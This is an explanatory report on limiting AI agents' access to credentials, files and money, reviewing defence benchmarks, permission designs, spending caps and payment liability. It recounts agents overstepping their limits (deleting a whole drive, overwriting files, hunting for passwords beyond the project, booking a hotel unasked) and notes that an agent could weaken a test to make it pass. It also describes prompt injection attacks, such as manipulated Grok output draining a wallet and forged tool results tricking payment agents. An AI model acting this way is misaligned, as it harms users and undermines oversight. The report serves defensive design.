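PAuth also stopped all 634 incorrect calls in the test, whichever wording the researchers used. In each case the service would ask the user, so the result doesn't show how many a real user would have approved. The translation costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task, and each service has to pay for its own. Each service also sees the full text of the task, so a bank might learn about a medical appointment mentioned in the same request. Services that don't want to change could sit behind a trusted broker that performs PAuth's checks and holds ordinary OAuth tokens, but the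 protection would then depend on the broker.

### Measuring what a defence leaves open

Tests like these usually report how many attacks succeeded and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. Both figures depend partly on the agent. If the agent ignores an injected instruction, it never attempts the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether the defence would have blocked it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a standard AgentDojo attack no longer worked on the agent tested, even without a defence.

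Ajar therefore doesn't run the agent. It takes the correct solution to each AgentDojo task, stops at various points and asks the defence whether it would allow particular calls. Some are calls the task requires, and others are excess calls. It then calculates two main scores:

- Leakage is the total weight of the excess calls the defence allows, divided by the total weight of all the excess calls Ajar tried. The weight is 1 for reading or drafting something of the user's own, 3 for a reversible action that affects someone else, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects someone else or involves money.
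- Sufficiency is the share of required calls that the defence allows, averaged over the tasks.

Suppose Ajar tries four excess calls, one of each weight, with a total weight of 40. If a defence blocks only the worst call, which has a weight of 27, its leakage is 13/40, or 0.325. If it blocks the other three but allows the worst, its leakage is 27/40, or 0.675. Sufficiency is also needed, because a defence that blocks every call has no leakage but is useless.

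The table shows the results when Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote the rules or made the decisions. Permission Assistant predicts whether the user would permit each call. CaMeL tracks where the values in a call came from. AC4A writes one access policy for each task, and Claude Code's auto mode has a model judge each call. The last two rows are reference points that Ajar builds from the correct solutions.

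| Defence | Leakage | Sufficiency | Tasks completed without → with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.0810 | 0.961 | 85.6% → 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0895 | 0.700 | 86.6% → 64.9% |
| Progent | 0.1026 | 0.902 | 87.6% → 87.6% |
| AC4A | 0.1113 | 0.715 | 85.6% → 50.5% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.3009 | not measured | 92.4% → 89.0% |
| Rules that check only tool names | 0.3551 | 1.00 | not measured |
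| Rules with exact arguments | 0.0020 | 0.91 | not measured |

In the last two rows, rules that limited the agent to the necessary tools would have allowed 99 of the benchmark's 609 attacks, while rules that also fixed the tools' arguments would have allowed one. But such rules depend on knowing the correct solution in advance, which nobody does for a real task.

Progent and AC4A differ by less than 0.009 in leakage, but agents completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks with Progent. About two points of that gap existed without either defence. An organisation that compared only leakage would think the two were nearly equivalent and would miss that agents finished only about half of their tasks with AC4A, compared with about 86% without it. Sufficiency gives some warning of this, but it isn't a perfect guide because a single refusal in the wrong place can make a whole task fail.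 Permission Assistant allowed more of the required calls than Progent did, yet it reduced task completion by 11.3 points, while Progent didn't reduce it at all.

The order of the first four defences is uncertain. AC4A's leakage ranged from 0.0962 to 0.1364 over three identical runs, so the small gap between it and Progent doesn't show which is tighter. Also, 73% of the labels that mark a call as required, permitted or excess come from Ajar's own rules rather than AgentDojo's checks. These problems are less likely to explain the differences in completion, which are large.

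Ajar also shows that a system can support argument rules without using them well. In one task, the agent had to change a rent payment to 1,200. Progent allowed that, but it also allowed 12,000, 0 and 0.01, because the model that wrote its rules hadn't limited the amount. Updating the rules during a task helps. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's initial rules, its leakage rose from 0.1026 to 0.1605, while sufficiency barely changed. But the updates sometimes went wrong, and Progent refused 16 legitimate calls that it had allowed at another point in the same task.

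### Calls that are harmful only together

Checking each call separately may not prevent a leak like the one between the shop's support and newsletter agents, where neither agent exceeded its permissions. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise Progent and similar systems for focusing on single calls and missing risks that build up over several rounds of conversation or between agents.

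The SEAgent system labels each agent, tool and database, records how information moves between them, and applies rules to the whole path. A rule could block any path from customer records to external email, even one that passes through a second agent. SEAgent stopped every attack in its developers' tests. However, it relies on correct labels and trustworthy tools, and people must decide which paths to forbid.

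Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes preventing some of these combinations when the organisation issues credentials. An agent's role sets the most access it can ever receive, software selects what the current task needs, and further rules prohibit dangerous combinations. The shop could let an agent read customer records in one task and send outside mail in another, but never give it both credentials at once. This would prevent a direct leak within either task, provided the agent can't save the records and retrieve them later.

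## How to limit what an agent reads, changes and deletes in files

Narrow credentials don't protect an organisation if the agent can open a file containing one that allows more, as PocketOS's agent did. Read access is risky even though reading changes nothing, because files hold passwords, access tokens and customers' personal details. Whatever an agent reads becomes part of its context, the text the model works from. If the model runs on a provider's servers, reading a file sends its contents outside the organisation's computers. The program around the model may also save a transcript, and the model may copy what it read into a command, an email or a commit (a saved set of changes to code).

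Agents can leak sensitive data without an attacker. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test in which the AI safety institutes of South Korea and Singapore gave three agents 12 routine tasks. One task was to move build settings from a private code repository to a public template. The files contained live deployment tokens, login keys and internal server addresses. Two of the three models did everything the task asked in every run, yet no model met all the safety criteria in more than 10% of runs. Each institute ran the task only ten times per model, so the exact rates are uncertain. The institutes deliberately left sensitive material where the agents could open it, so the result shows what can happen when an organisation relies on a model's judgement to leave secrets out.

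### How one password gets from a file to the public internet

Claude Code asks its user before it runs most shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Suppose a developer asks it to update a database. The password could then travel like this:

1. The agent reads the database password in a settings file and puts it in the command it wants to run.
2. The developer is tired of prompts and chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code saves the exact command, including the password, in a file called settings.local.json inside the project's folder.
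3. Claude Code tells Git on that computer to ignore the file. This setting doesn't travel with the project, so it gives no protection when somebody copies the folder to another computer.
4. The developer or the agent commits the file and uploads it to a public repository on GitHub. Deleting the file in a later commit leaves the password in the project's history.

The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for these files. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that the company found 104,185 copies, and that 1,122 of them (about 1%) contained at least one real secret. Those copies held 1,379 different secrets, including 379 database passwords. Apiiro didn't test whether the secrets still worked, but one organisation confirmed that its key had been live. The 1% is a share of published files, so it doesn't show how many Claude Code users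 have leaked a secret.

Apiiro also found that Claude had co-authored the commit that changed the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, according to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, argued that people must have created the exposed copies and checked them in by hand, because Claude Code sets Git to ignore the file. A co-author label doesn't show who decided to include the file, but it makes a purely manual explanation hard to accept for nearly half the cases. Even a developer who thinks about security "for a living" describes, on the website ironPeak, committing such a file with database passwords and API keys in it.

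Software that scans code for secrets catches only some of these leaks. Of the 1,122 files, the scanner gitleaks flagged 564 and the scanner TruffleHog flagged 643. Neither flagged 215 of them. Scanners search for the distinctive formats of keys, but a password in a command can be an ordinary word. Apiiro also found secrets in chat transcripts and in the notes that agents keep between sessions.

GitGuardian, which sells secret-scanning software, found that about 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, roughly twice the rate for GitHub as a whole (TechRadar, *Over 29 million secrets were leaked on GitHub in 2025*). The agent may not have caused the difference, since people who use coding agents may be less experienced or build more software that needs keys.

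The safest approach is to keep secrets out of every file the agent can read, for example by using a credential broker. If a secret does leak, its owner should replace it, because deleting the file doesn't remove the copies.

### The missing configuration file

Udinmwen (November 2026) reported in *'I leaked secrets'* that a coding assistant had exposed a company's live passwords during routine code review. According to the story's Danish edition, TechRadar's *Jeg har lækket hemmeligheder*, a quality assurance engineer asked the assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed it to a settings file for a GitLab token. That file also held passwords for live systems, a token for the internal staff system and a login for a business analytics tool. The assistant opened the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside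 AI service.

Later, the assistant worked in another copy of the project that didn't have the file. It searched elsewhere on the computer instead of stopping, and found more passwords. The missing file made the leak worse, but passwords for live systems had already leaked while the file was in place. The assistant eventually admitted that it had leaked secrets and rightly recommended replacing them.

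The story comes from NordLayer, a security company that observed the sessions with its monitoring tool, AI Scout. NordLayer has a commercial reason to publicise such cases, and it doesn't name the employer or the assistant. In its account, the passwords reached an AI provider, which is less serious than if a thief had obtained them. Still, the behaviour is believable, because PocketOS's agent also searched unrelated files when a credential didn't work.

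The company could have prevented the first leak by keeping the GitLab token in a separate file. It could have prevented the second only by stopping the assistant from reading anything outside the project.

### When agents overwrite and delete local files

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta reported that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI had destroyed his files. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes him describing himself as "a curious product manager" rather than a developer. He had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new folder inside it. The agent correctly said it couldn't rename the folder it was working in, and proposed creating the new folder, then moving the files.

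The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* says that the moves then overwrote all but one file. One would expect this result because many move commands treat the name of a missing destination folder as a new name for the file. If the missing folder is called "new", for example, the first file is renamed "new", the second takes the same name and replaces the first, and so on until only the last one survives.

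The second case involves Antigravity, Google's program for writing software with agents. On 27 November 2025, a developer needed to restart a server and asked the agent to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`. This Windows command deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt, and the agent ran it on the whole D: drive. The developer said attempts to recover the files largely failed. Google said it was investigating.

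TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* attributes the deletion command to Turbo mode, a setting that lets the agent run commands without asking for approval. An approval prompt might have prevented the deletion if the developer had noticed that the path was too short. Later, in July 2026, a user reported in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Antigravity had wiped a C: drive, but nobody else has verified this.

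Both 2025 cases also rely mainly on users' reports, so they are weaker evidence than the PocketOS case, where two companies confirmed the same command. But they show why different mistakes need different limits. Antigravity's agent only had to delete files in one cache folder, so blocking it from writing anywhere else would have saved the rest of the drive. That limit wouldn't have saved Gupta's files, because his task required the agent to move them. He needed either a copy of the folder or a move command that won't overwrite existing files.

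### Read, write and execute

Operating systems such as Linux and macOS have three basic file permissions. Read permission lets a program see a file's contents, write permission lets it change them, and execute permission lets it run the file as a program.

The same permissions work differently for folders. Reading a folder means listing the names in it, and executing it means passing through to what is inside. Creating, renaming or deleting a file requires write and execute permission for the folder, and usually no permission for the file itself. An agent can therefore delete a file that it isn't allowed to change, as long as it can write to the folder. Somebody who marks an important file "read-only" and leaves it in the agent's working folder has not protected it from deletion. (Windows has separate permissions for deleting.)

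Execute permission can be the most powerful of the three. An agent that can run Python can write a short script that reads or deletes any file its account can access. The script itself doesn't need execute permission, because Python only has to read it. File limits therefore have to cover every program the agent starts, as well as the agent's own tools.

### Where the rule is enforced

Suppose an organisation wants to keep an agent out of .env, a file that often holds passwords. It can put the rule in the prompt, in the agent's software or in the operating system.

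| Where the rule is | Example | What it prevents | How the agent could still read the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction not to open .env | Nothing for certain, though it makes the mistake less likely | The model ignores the rule or follows an injected instruction |
| Agent's software | The file-reading tool refuses to open .env | Reading the file with that tool | The agent runs a shell command or script that opens it |
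| Operating system | The agent's account has no permission to read .env | Reading by any program under that account | It finds a copy elsewhere, or uses a service that has its own access |

SaaStr's code freeze was a rule in a prompt, but a rule in the agent's software can also be weak. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that an agent's shell commands can open all files, including those outside the project and those that Git ignores. The commands can also read all but three of the session's environment variables, which are settings that programs share and that often include passwords. An ignore list that looks like a security rule may therefore restrict only some of the agent's tools.

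People can get around these limits too. In a second case from NordLayer, an employee's assistant couldn't open internal pages through the company's official connection. The employee asked whether an API token would work instead, and the token worked.

Some software rules also depend on a model, as in Claude Code's auto mode. Tu and Tu report Anthropic's finding that the mode's AI classifiers missed about nine of 52 overeager actions (17%). Cherny recommended auto mode as an alternative to saved permission rules but agreed with a reader that it could expose secrets in the same way.

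An operating system enforces its rules whatever the model outputs. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a tool for testing coding agents under operating-system limits. The limits cover network connections, files and administrator privileges, and apply to every program in the agent's environment. Under the strictest setting, the agent can write only to a few locations. Such limits can also stop an agent from finishing legitimate work.

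The operating system can protect files from an agent only if someone gives the agent fewer permissions than its user. Boundary-Bench's mildest setting removes administrator powers but doesn't restrict file access. That protects system files, but it wouldn't protect the user's own documents. To protect those, the agent needs its own account or a sandbox that contains only the files for its task.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviews 142 studies and finds that most defences for AI-assisted programming rely on the model's judgement. It lists enforceable limits on an agent's authority as an open research problem. Much of the technology needed to enforce limits on file access has existed for decades, but deciding what those limits should be for a particular task is harder.

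### A file policy for one failing test

Suppose the shop's delivery charges are a penny too high, and an automatic test fails as a result. The shop asks an agent to fix the code so that the test passes. The code is in Python, and the agent works in a sandbox under its own account. A reasonable policy might be:

| Files | Read | Write | Execute | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| src/delivery.py | Yes | Yes | No | It calculates the charge |
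| Other files in src | Yes | No | No | The delivery code uses them |
| tests/test_delivery.py and its sample data | Yes | No | No | The agent needs to see the test but shouldn't change it |
| Python and its installed libraries | Yes | No | Yes | They run the test |
| An empty temporary folder | Yes | Yes | No | The test saves temporary files there |
| .env, production settings and saved agent transcripts | No | No | No | They may contain secrets |
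| The project's Git history | No | No | No | Old commits may contain secrets, and a person will commit the fix |
| Everything else | No | No | No | The task doesn't need it |

(The folders also need permission to list their contents and pass through them.)

The agent can't write to the test because it could otherwise weaken the test to make it pass. If the test needs a database, the shop can supply a made-up password for a test database, so the agent never needs the real password. The sandbox should also block internet access, because the agent could otherwise send the shop's source code to someone else without breaking any of these rules.

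Even this small policy could block edits it is meant to allow. Many editing programs save a file by writing a new version beside it and then replacing the original, which requires permission to write to the folder. The policy doesn't grant that permission, so the edit would fail. The shop could give the agent a tool that edits the file in place. Making all of src writable would be easier, but the agent could then delete any file in it.

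The fault might also turn out to be in another file. *Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes granting access for one step, then revoking it. In its example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from src/api.py to src/serialization.py. The agent starts with access to the first file, the relevant test and the command that runs the test. A rule written in advance lets it request the second file, and a program called PORTICO grants the request and revokes access when that step ends. If the agent asks for an unrelated note about packaging, PORTICO refuses. Revoking access limits writing more effectively than reading, because the agent can't change the file again but may still have what it read in its context.

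### AuthBench: can a model write the policy itself?

Few people would write a table like the shop's for every task, so it would help if a model could. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic terminal tasks released in May. The model receives a task and a description of the computer the task will run on, and must specify which files the agent may read, write and execute. People reviewed the correct permissions for each task. AuthBench also runs programs that check whether the agent can complete the task under the model's policy and whether an attack succeeds.

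Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed and also granted unnecessary or sensitive ones. This is worse than being consistently too strict or too lenient. In the shop's case, a model might omit the temporary folder but allow the agent to read .env, so the test would fail to run and the passwords would still be exposed. Telling the model to be stricter might remove .env from the list, but it might also remove the Python libraries.

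Giving the models more time to reason didn't solve the problem. Each model just made its own kind of mistake more consistently. Some produced broad policies that exposed sensitive files, and others produced tight policies that made the task fail.

Yan and colleagues think the difficulty comes from asking a model to find everything the task needs and reject everything else in one answer. They therefore split the work into two passes. The model first goes through the task step by step and lists every permission that each step might need. It then checks whether the task justifies each permission and whether the file is sensitive. For the failing test, the first pass might include the temporary folder, the libraries and .env, because the shop's program normally loads its settings from .env. The second pass should remove .env, because the test can run with invented settings.

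This method raised success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, though the typical gain was probably smaller. It also made attacks less successful on every model tested. The order makes sense because a reviewer can see an unnecessary permission on the list but would have to think of a missing one.

An organisation could follow the same order and add some safeguards. After the model drafts and reviews the policy, ordinary software could remove any access the policy gives to known secrets. The agent could then try the task on a copy of the project, and a person could decide whether to allow access to each file that the operating system had refused to open.

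## How to limit an agent's authority over money

An agent that can spend money needs limits on how much it can send, how often and to whom, in addition to the limits on credentials and files described so far. One reason is that some payments are final. A customer can dispute a card purchase, but money sent on a typical blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, comes back only if the recipient agrees to return it.

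Small mistakes also add up quickly. If an agent wrongly concludes that a $20 payment has failed and resends it every five seconds, it spends $14,400 in an hour.

The customer's bank may not notice anything wrong, because it sees a valid login followed by ordinary payments. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

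### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave an agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. ForkLog reports that he told it to turn this into $1 million and gave it an account on X. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR, after the agent, and assigned 5% of the supply to the agent's wallet. According to SolanaFloor, the agent often sent small amounts of LOBSTAR to people who asked it for help.

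A user called Treasure David asked for 4 SOL, worth about $310, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him 52.4 million LOBSTAR, which was all it had.

There are two explanations for the amount. BlockEden.xyz's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (2026), a company blog post, blames a decimal error, saying the agent confused 52,439 LOBSTAR, worth 4 SOL, with a thousand times as many. According to Pash, as reported in DEXTools' *AI Agent Lobstar Wilde Accidentally Transfers $250K in Tokens*, a session reset wiped the agent's memory of what it owned, so it assumed all the LOBSTAR in its wallet was newly purchased. Pash's version is more convincing. If the agent sent everything it had, a decimal error would explain the amount only by coincidence, because the agent's holding would have to be exactly a thousand times the intended gift.

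Reported values for the transfer range from $250,000 to $450,000. Each is the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, which implies about 0.48 cents per token for the lower figure and 0.86 cents for the higher. MEXC reports that LOBSTAR rose by about 190% within 24 hours of the mistake, so the valuation depends heavily on when someone looked up the price.

The recipient couldn't sell at any of those prices. Tokens like LOBSTAR often trade in a pool that holds the token and another currency. The pool's program keeps the product of the two amounts constant, so the more someone sells, the less he gets for each token. Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $50,000, so each token costs half a cent. At that price, 50 million tokens are worth $250,000, but someone who sells them all to the pool gets only $41,667, which leaves 60 million tokens and $8,333 in the pool. BlockEden.xyz estimates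 that the real recipient got about $40,000. MEXC, a weaker source, says he kept only a few thousand dollars after reinvesting and losing money.

BlockEden.xyz notes that Coinbase had launched wallets with spending limits on 11 February, and argues that a session cap of $10,000 would have blocked the transfer. It probably would have, if the wallet could value LOBSTAR in dollars. A cap of 100,000 LOBSTAR would have blocked it at any token price. The wallet itself would have to enforce either cap, because the agent had lost track of its holdings.

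### Grok and Bankr

In May 2026, an attacker posted a message on X that manipulated the output of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankrbot, an agent that could make transfers from a wallet linked to Grok, treated that output as a payment order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens from the wallet. The OECD's entry *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. Software wrote the entry, so the figure may not be the final loss.

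The order did come from Grok, but that didn't show that anyone entitled to spend the money wanted the payment. This is the confused deputy problem again, because Grok replies to the public, and a stranger who could influence its replies could in effect write payment orders. A better design would accept orders only from the wallet's owner, through a channel strangers can't write to, and would treat Grok's replies as ordinary text. A list of approved recipients would also have stopped the transfer, as long as the attacker couldn't add to it.

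### Four kinds of spending limit

Suppose the shop from the earlier examples lets an agent pay its suppliers, with a limit of $500 per payment. That stops a single payment of $50,000, but the agent can still send $50,000 in 100 payments of $500. If the shop adds a cap of $1,000 a day, the agent can make only two $500 payments each day.

| Limit | Example | What it stops | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
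| Per payment | $500 | One very large payment | Many payments of $500 |
| Per period | $1,000 a day | Fast repetition | $1,000 every day until someone notices |
| Per recipient | Two named suppliers, $600 a week each | Payments to strangers | Paying a supplier for goods that never arrived |
| Per asset | US dollars only | Giving away tokens or shares | Any mistake in dollars |

The daily cap limits the loss to $1,000 for each day before somebody notices. If the owner checks the account every two weeks, the agent could lose $14,000.

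How well a spending cap works also depends on how the payment service counts payments. If a $1,000 daily cap resets at midnight, an agent can spend $1,000 just before and another $1,000 just after, so a rolling 24-hour limit is safer. If the agent sends ten payments at once and the service checks each one against only the total of completed payments, all ten may pass. The service should therefore count a payment as soon as it accepts it. Five agents with separate $1,000 daily caps can take $5,000 a day from the same account, so the account needs its own cap. If each invoice has a unique reference that the service accepts only once, an agent cannot pay the same invoice twice.

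Some jobs don't suit a short list of recipients. An agent that handles refunds may have to pay any customer, but the shop can require each refund to go to the card used for the order and cap it at the order's price.

An organisation can also give the agent a separate account with little money in it. Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce + Personal Agents* describes a similar product, OnePay's "spend pockets", which cap what an agent can spend. It also reports that the entrepreneur Ilan Zerbib asked his agent to help find a nice hotel in Tokyo, and the agent booked three nights at a luxury one without his permission. A small balance would have prevented that booking, but it might also have prevented one he wanted. A person can approve payments above the agent's limits.

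### APort Vault

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tests whether a fixed check between an agent's payment request and the payment prevents forbidden transfers. Between March and August 2026, members of the public competed for $6,500 in prizes by trying to trick a payment agent in a simulated bank. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 models from eight companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. He founded APort Technologies, which makes the check, so this isn't an independent evaluation, but he has published the data and the scoring code.

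The main results come from three configurations whose rules allowed the agent to pay only one or three approved recipients, up to a set amount. In one condition, every transfer the model requested went through, while in the other, ordinary software first checked each request against these rules. Each run is one attack on one model, using either the attacker's last message or the whole conversation.

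| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs in which the model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a completed payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The totals differ because some runs with the check are missing. When the same model was tested against the same attack in the same form both with and without the check, there were 105 forbidden payments without it and none with it.

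The zero is unsurprising, because software that checks each recipient against a list should never pay anyone who isn't on it. But the test does show that the software worked without blocking everything. It refused only 187 of 25,640 transfer requests, 148 of them because of the recipient.

The 69,297 runs came from 790 sessions and are not independent, because many of the attacks came from the same people. If the true failure rate were above 0.38% of sessions (3/790), the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. This bound applies only to similar attacks.

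Without the check, all 140 failures came from 24 sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. In one group of 103 attempts, attackers wrote text that looked like a result from the bank's tool for verifying recipients. Given the full conversations, seven models made a total of 111 forbidden payments. The check wasn't vulnerable to this trick because its result depended on the recipient and not on the conversation.

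Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient, but using one of those may not be enough. Uchibeke notes that the prizes were small and a more determined attacker might do better. He also found that no attack worked on more than five models, so switching models might defeat a known attack but give little protection against the next one.

Even with the check, attackers' messages led to payments in 36.6% of runs. All that money went to approved recipients, and in most cases the agent's instructions allowed documented payments to them, but nobody judged whether each payment was justified. A recipient list can't stop a shop's agent from paying an approved supplier money the shop doesn't owe. Uchibeke also didn't test ordinary requests, so the results don't show how often the check would block a legitimate payment.

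In a separate configuration, the agent had no permission to pay anyone, but its prompt told it to try anyway and said that a guard would intercept the request. Without the check, 5,362 of 22,320 runs ended in a payment. With the check, none of 20,109 runs did, although the models made 9,385 requests in 4,960 of them. The models often tried again after a refusal, so a control that occasionally fails may have to block several requests in one run.

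### When every payment is within the limits

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) tested a guard for cryptocurrency wallets that checks a transaction's effects as well as its recipient. The guard simulates each transaction and compares the result with the owner's policy. Prices and blockchain programs can change between that check and the transaction, so the guard also attaches conditions, such as a minimum amount the wallet must receive. If any condition fails, the wallet cancels the entire transaction.

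In a small trial, Claude Opus and Claude Haiku each used a wallet for ten tasks, six of which contained injected instructions. Both models ignored a false invoice and a fake exchange. Both tried to deposit money in a fake bridge, a service that claims to move money between blockchains, but the guard blocked the deposits. Haiku also reported trying to follow two other injections, but a safety filter in the software running it blocked them before they reached the guard.

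Only one of the six attacks reached the guard, so the trial is weak evidence of how reliable the guard is. Ghosh had told the models that they were using a research testbed, which may have made them more careful. The guard refused the fake bridge because the transaction sent money out of the wallet and returned nothing, but a real bridge also returns nothing at first. An owner who wanted to use a real bridge would have to approve it in advance, and the protection would then depend on the list of approved bridges.

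Ghosh also ran 260 scripted scenarios. The guard prevented 131 of 140 harmful ones and allowed 117 of 120 harmless ones, though Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios. All nine failures were slow drains, the same problem as the shop's $500 payments. The attacker's exchange kept about 1.8% of each trade, which was below the guard's 3% limit, so this limit did not block any of the trades. A budget of $5,000 per session held the losses to between $4,530 and $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without the guard.

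The budget also blocked nine of 200 harmless transactions in a test over five sessions, because ordinary trading fees counted towards it. A larger budget would have blocked fewer but allowed a larger theft.

Asking another AI model to review transactions was less effective than using the guard. On a subset of the scenarios, a Claude model prevented 58.3% of the attacks, while the guard prevented 93.3%. In one kind of attack, the attacker changed an exchange's program after the check. The reviewer approved two of five such attacks without a simulation. It approved all five when shown one, because the simulation showed the exchange as it was before the change.

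### Signed mandates

Spending limits control what an agent can pay, but they may not resolve a dispute over what the customer wanted. Gong (2026) says in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that people need to be able to establish who authorised a payment, what mandate limited it and whether the seller delivered. A signed mandate is meant to record the first two.

For example, the shop's owner might sign a statement that the agent may buy packaging from two named suppliers for up to $600 a week until 31 December. The owner's device calculates a digital signature from the exact text and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key produced the signature and that the text is unchanged. If someone changes $600 to $6,000, the signature no longer matches.

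Payment companies are starting to build systems to limit agents' authority over money. Visa has introduced a Trusted Agent Protocol. *Agentic payments need clear consent and security rules* (Rai, 2026) says the protocol helps merchants verify an agent's identity and find out what it is permitted to do. According to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, Visa also requires companies that offer agent payments to verify the user's instruction, enforce controls that match it and keep records. There is no common standard yet, but an executive at the payments company Juspay said in October 2026 that standards could emerge within 12 to 18 months (Lukka, 2026, *BFSI Summit*).

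In PAuth, described earlier, the user signs the task. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose a protocol in which the agent provider's software signs a record of what the agent did:

1. The provider makes a promise that software can check, such as never paying merchants outside an approved list or exceeding a set amount per payment. It deposits money to back the promise.
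2. If a payment needs the customer's approval, the software records the exact action the customer approved. Approval to pay one merchant doesn't cover a payment to another.
3. After each action, the software calculates a short code from the whole record so far, signs it and sends it to the customer. If the provider later edits the record, the code no longer matches.
4. If the customer claims that the agent broke the promise, an independent verifier checks the record. The customer is paid from the deposit if the claim is correct, or if the provider can't produce a matching record within three days.

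Resolving a dispute may require both the user's signature, which is evidence of what the user authorised, and the provider's signature, which is evidence of what the agent did.

Hua and colleagues tested their system on three benchmarks. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8% after they changed the agents to record approvals and important actions in a structured form. Its false alarm rate was about 7%. The protocol assumes that the provider installs the recording software correctly and that the agent can't bypass it, because a signature can't reveal an unrecorded action.

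A valid signature also doesn't prove that the owner understood the mandate, or that nobody else had the owner's key. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?* describes a hypothetical customer who asks an agent for the best deal on running shoes and receives a pair they would never have chosen. A signed request would prove what the customer asked for, but the two sides could still disagree about what "best deal" meant. An injected instruction could also make the shop's agent spend its full $600 on packaging the shop doesn't need, without breaking the mandate.

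### Agents in customers' bank accounts

According to *Scoop*, an Axios report published on 22 October (Mills, 2026), major US banks have found AI agents working in customers' accounts without the banks' permission. Mills's unnamed sources say customers have generally given these agents their usernames and passwords. Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so letting an agent log in breaks the rules even when the customer wants everything the agent does.

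Some agents also seemed to act without instructions. In CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills describes an agent that called a bank to complain without first asking the account holder. She also says agents weren't hacking into accounts and emptying them. Neither report gives the number of agents or any financial losses, so they are better evidence of banks' concern than of customer losses.

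Several banks are restricting all outside agents because they find it hard to restrict them selectively. One executive told Mills that their bank struggles to tell agents apart or work out whether a customer has authorised one. Mills's sources say that Morgan Stanley has begun blocking outside agents, and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are also restricting access. Morgan Stanley told CBS News that it had not observed any unauthorised agent activity, but it may be blocking agents as a precaution. Richard Wurster, chief executive of Charles Schwab, said he now expects a daily report on how many times the company has blocked an agent, according to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*.

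Banks are also rewriting their terms of service. New terms can't stop an agent that has the right password, but they may help a bank argue that it isn't responsible for what the agent does.

Read-only access lets an agent see balances and transactions but not move money. Budgeting programs such as Quicken already work this way, and most banks allow such access or are moving towards it. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, suggested it as an option for banks that want to limit agents, and said full access with a customer's credentials was "a different risk category".

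What an agent can do with a bank account depends partly on how the customer connects it. Mother Jones explains that Meta's personal agent, Muse, connects to accounts through the data-sharing service Plaid. Some customers give Plaid their bank password, while others approve the connection through the bank's own website. A password normally allows everything the customer can do, whereas a connection approved through the bank can have narrower permissions. Even a read-only agent can leak a customer's statements, and it can make payments if it also has a browser logged in to the customer's bank.

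### Who bears the loss

In the United States, the answer depends partly on how the agent paid. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's summary, describes three sets of rules:

| Type of payment | When the payment counts as authorised | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account (Regulation E) | The consumer gave the agent credentials to make payments, even if it exceeded its instructions | The consumer |
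| Consumer credit card (Regulation Z) | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The consumer, or the merchant if the consumer didn't accept the goods or they weren't delivered as agreed |
| Business payment order or any wire transfer (Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code) | The bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith | The customer |

A customer can lose much more money to their own agent than to a thief. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* says that the law typically limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, if the consumer gives the bank proper notice. If a thief steals a debit card and spends $5,000, a customer who reports it promptly should lose no more than $500. But if the customer gave an agent their bank login and the agent wrongly transferred $5,000, the customer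 might lose all of it.

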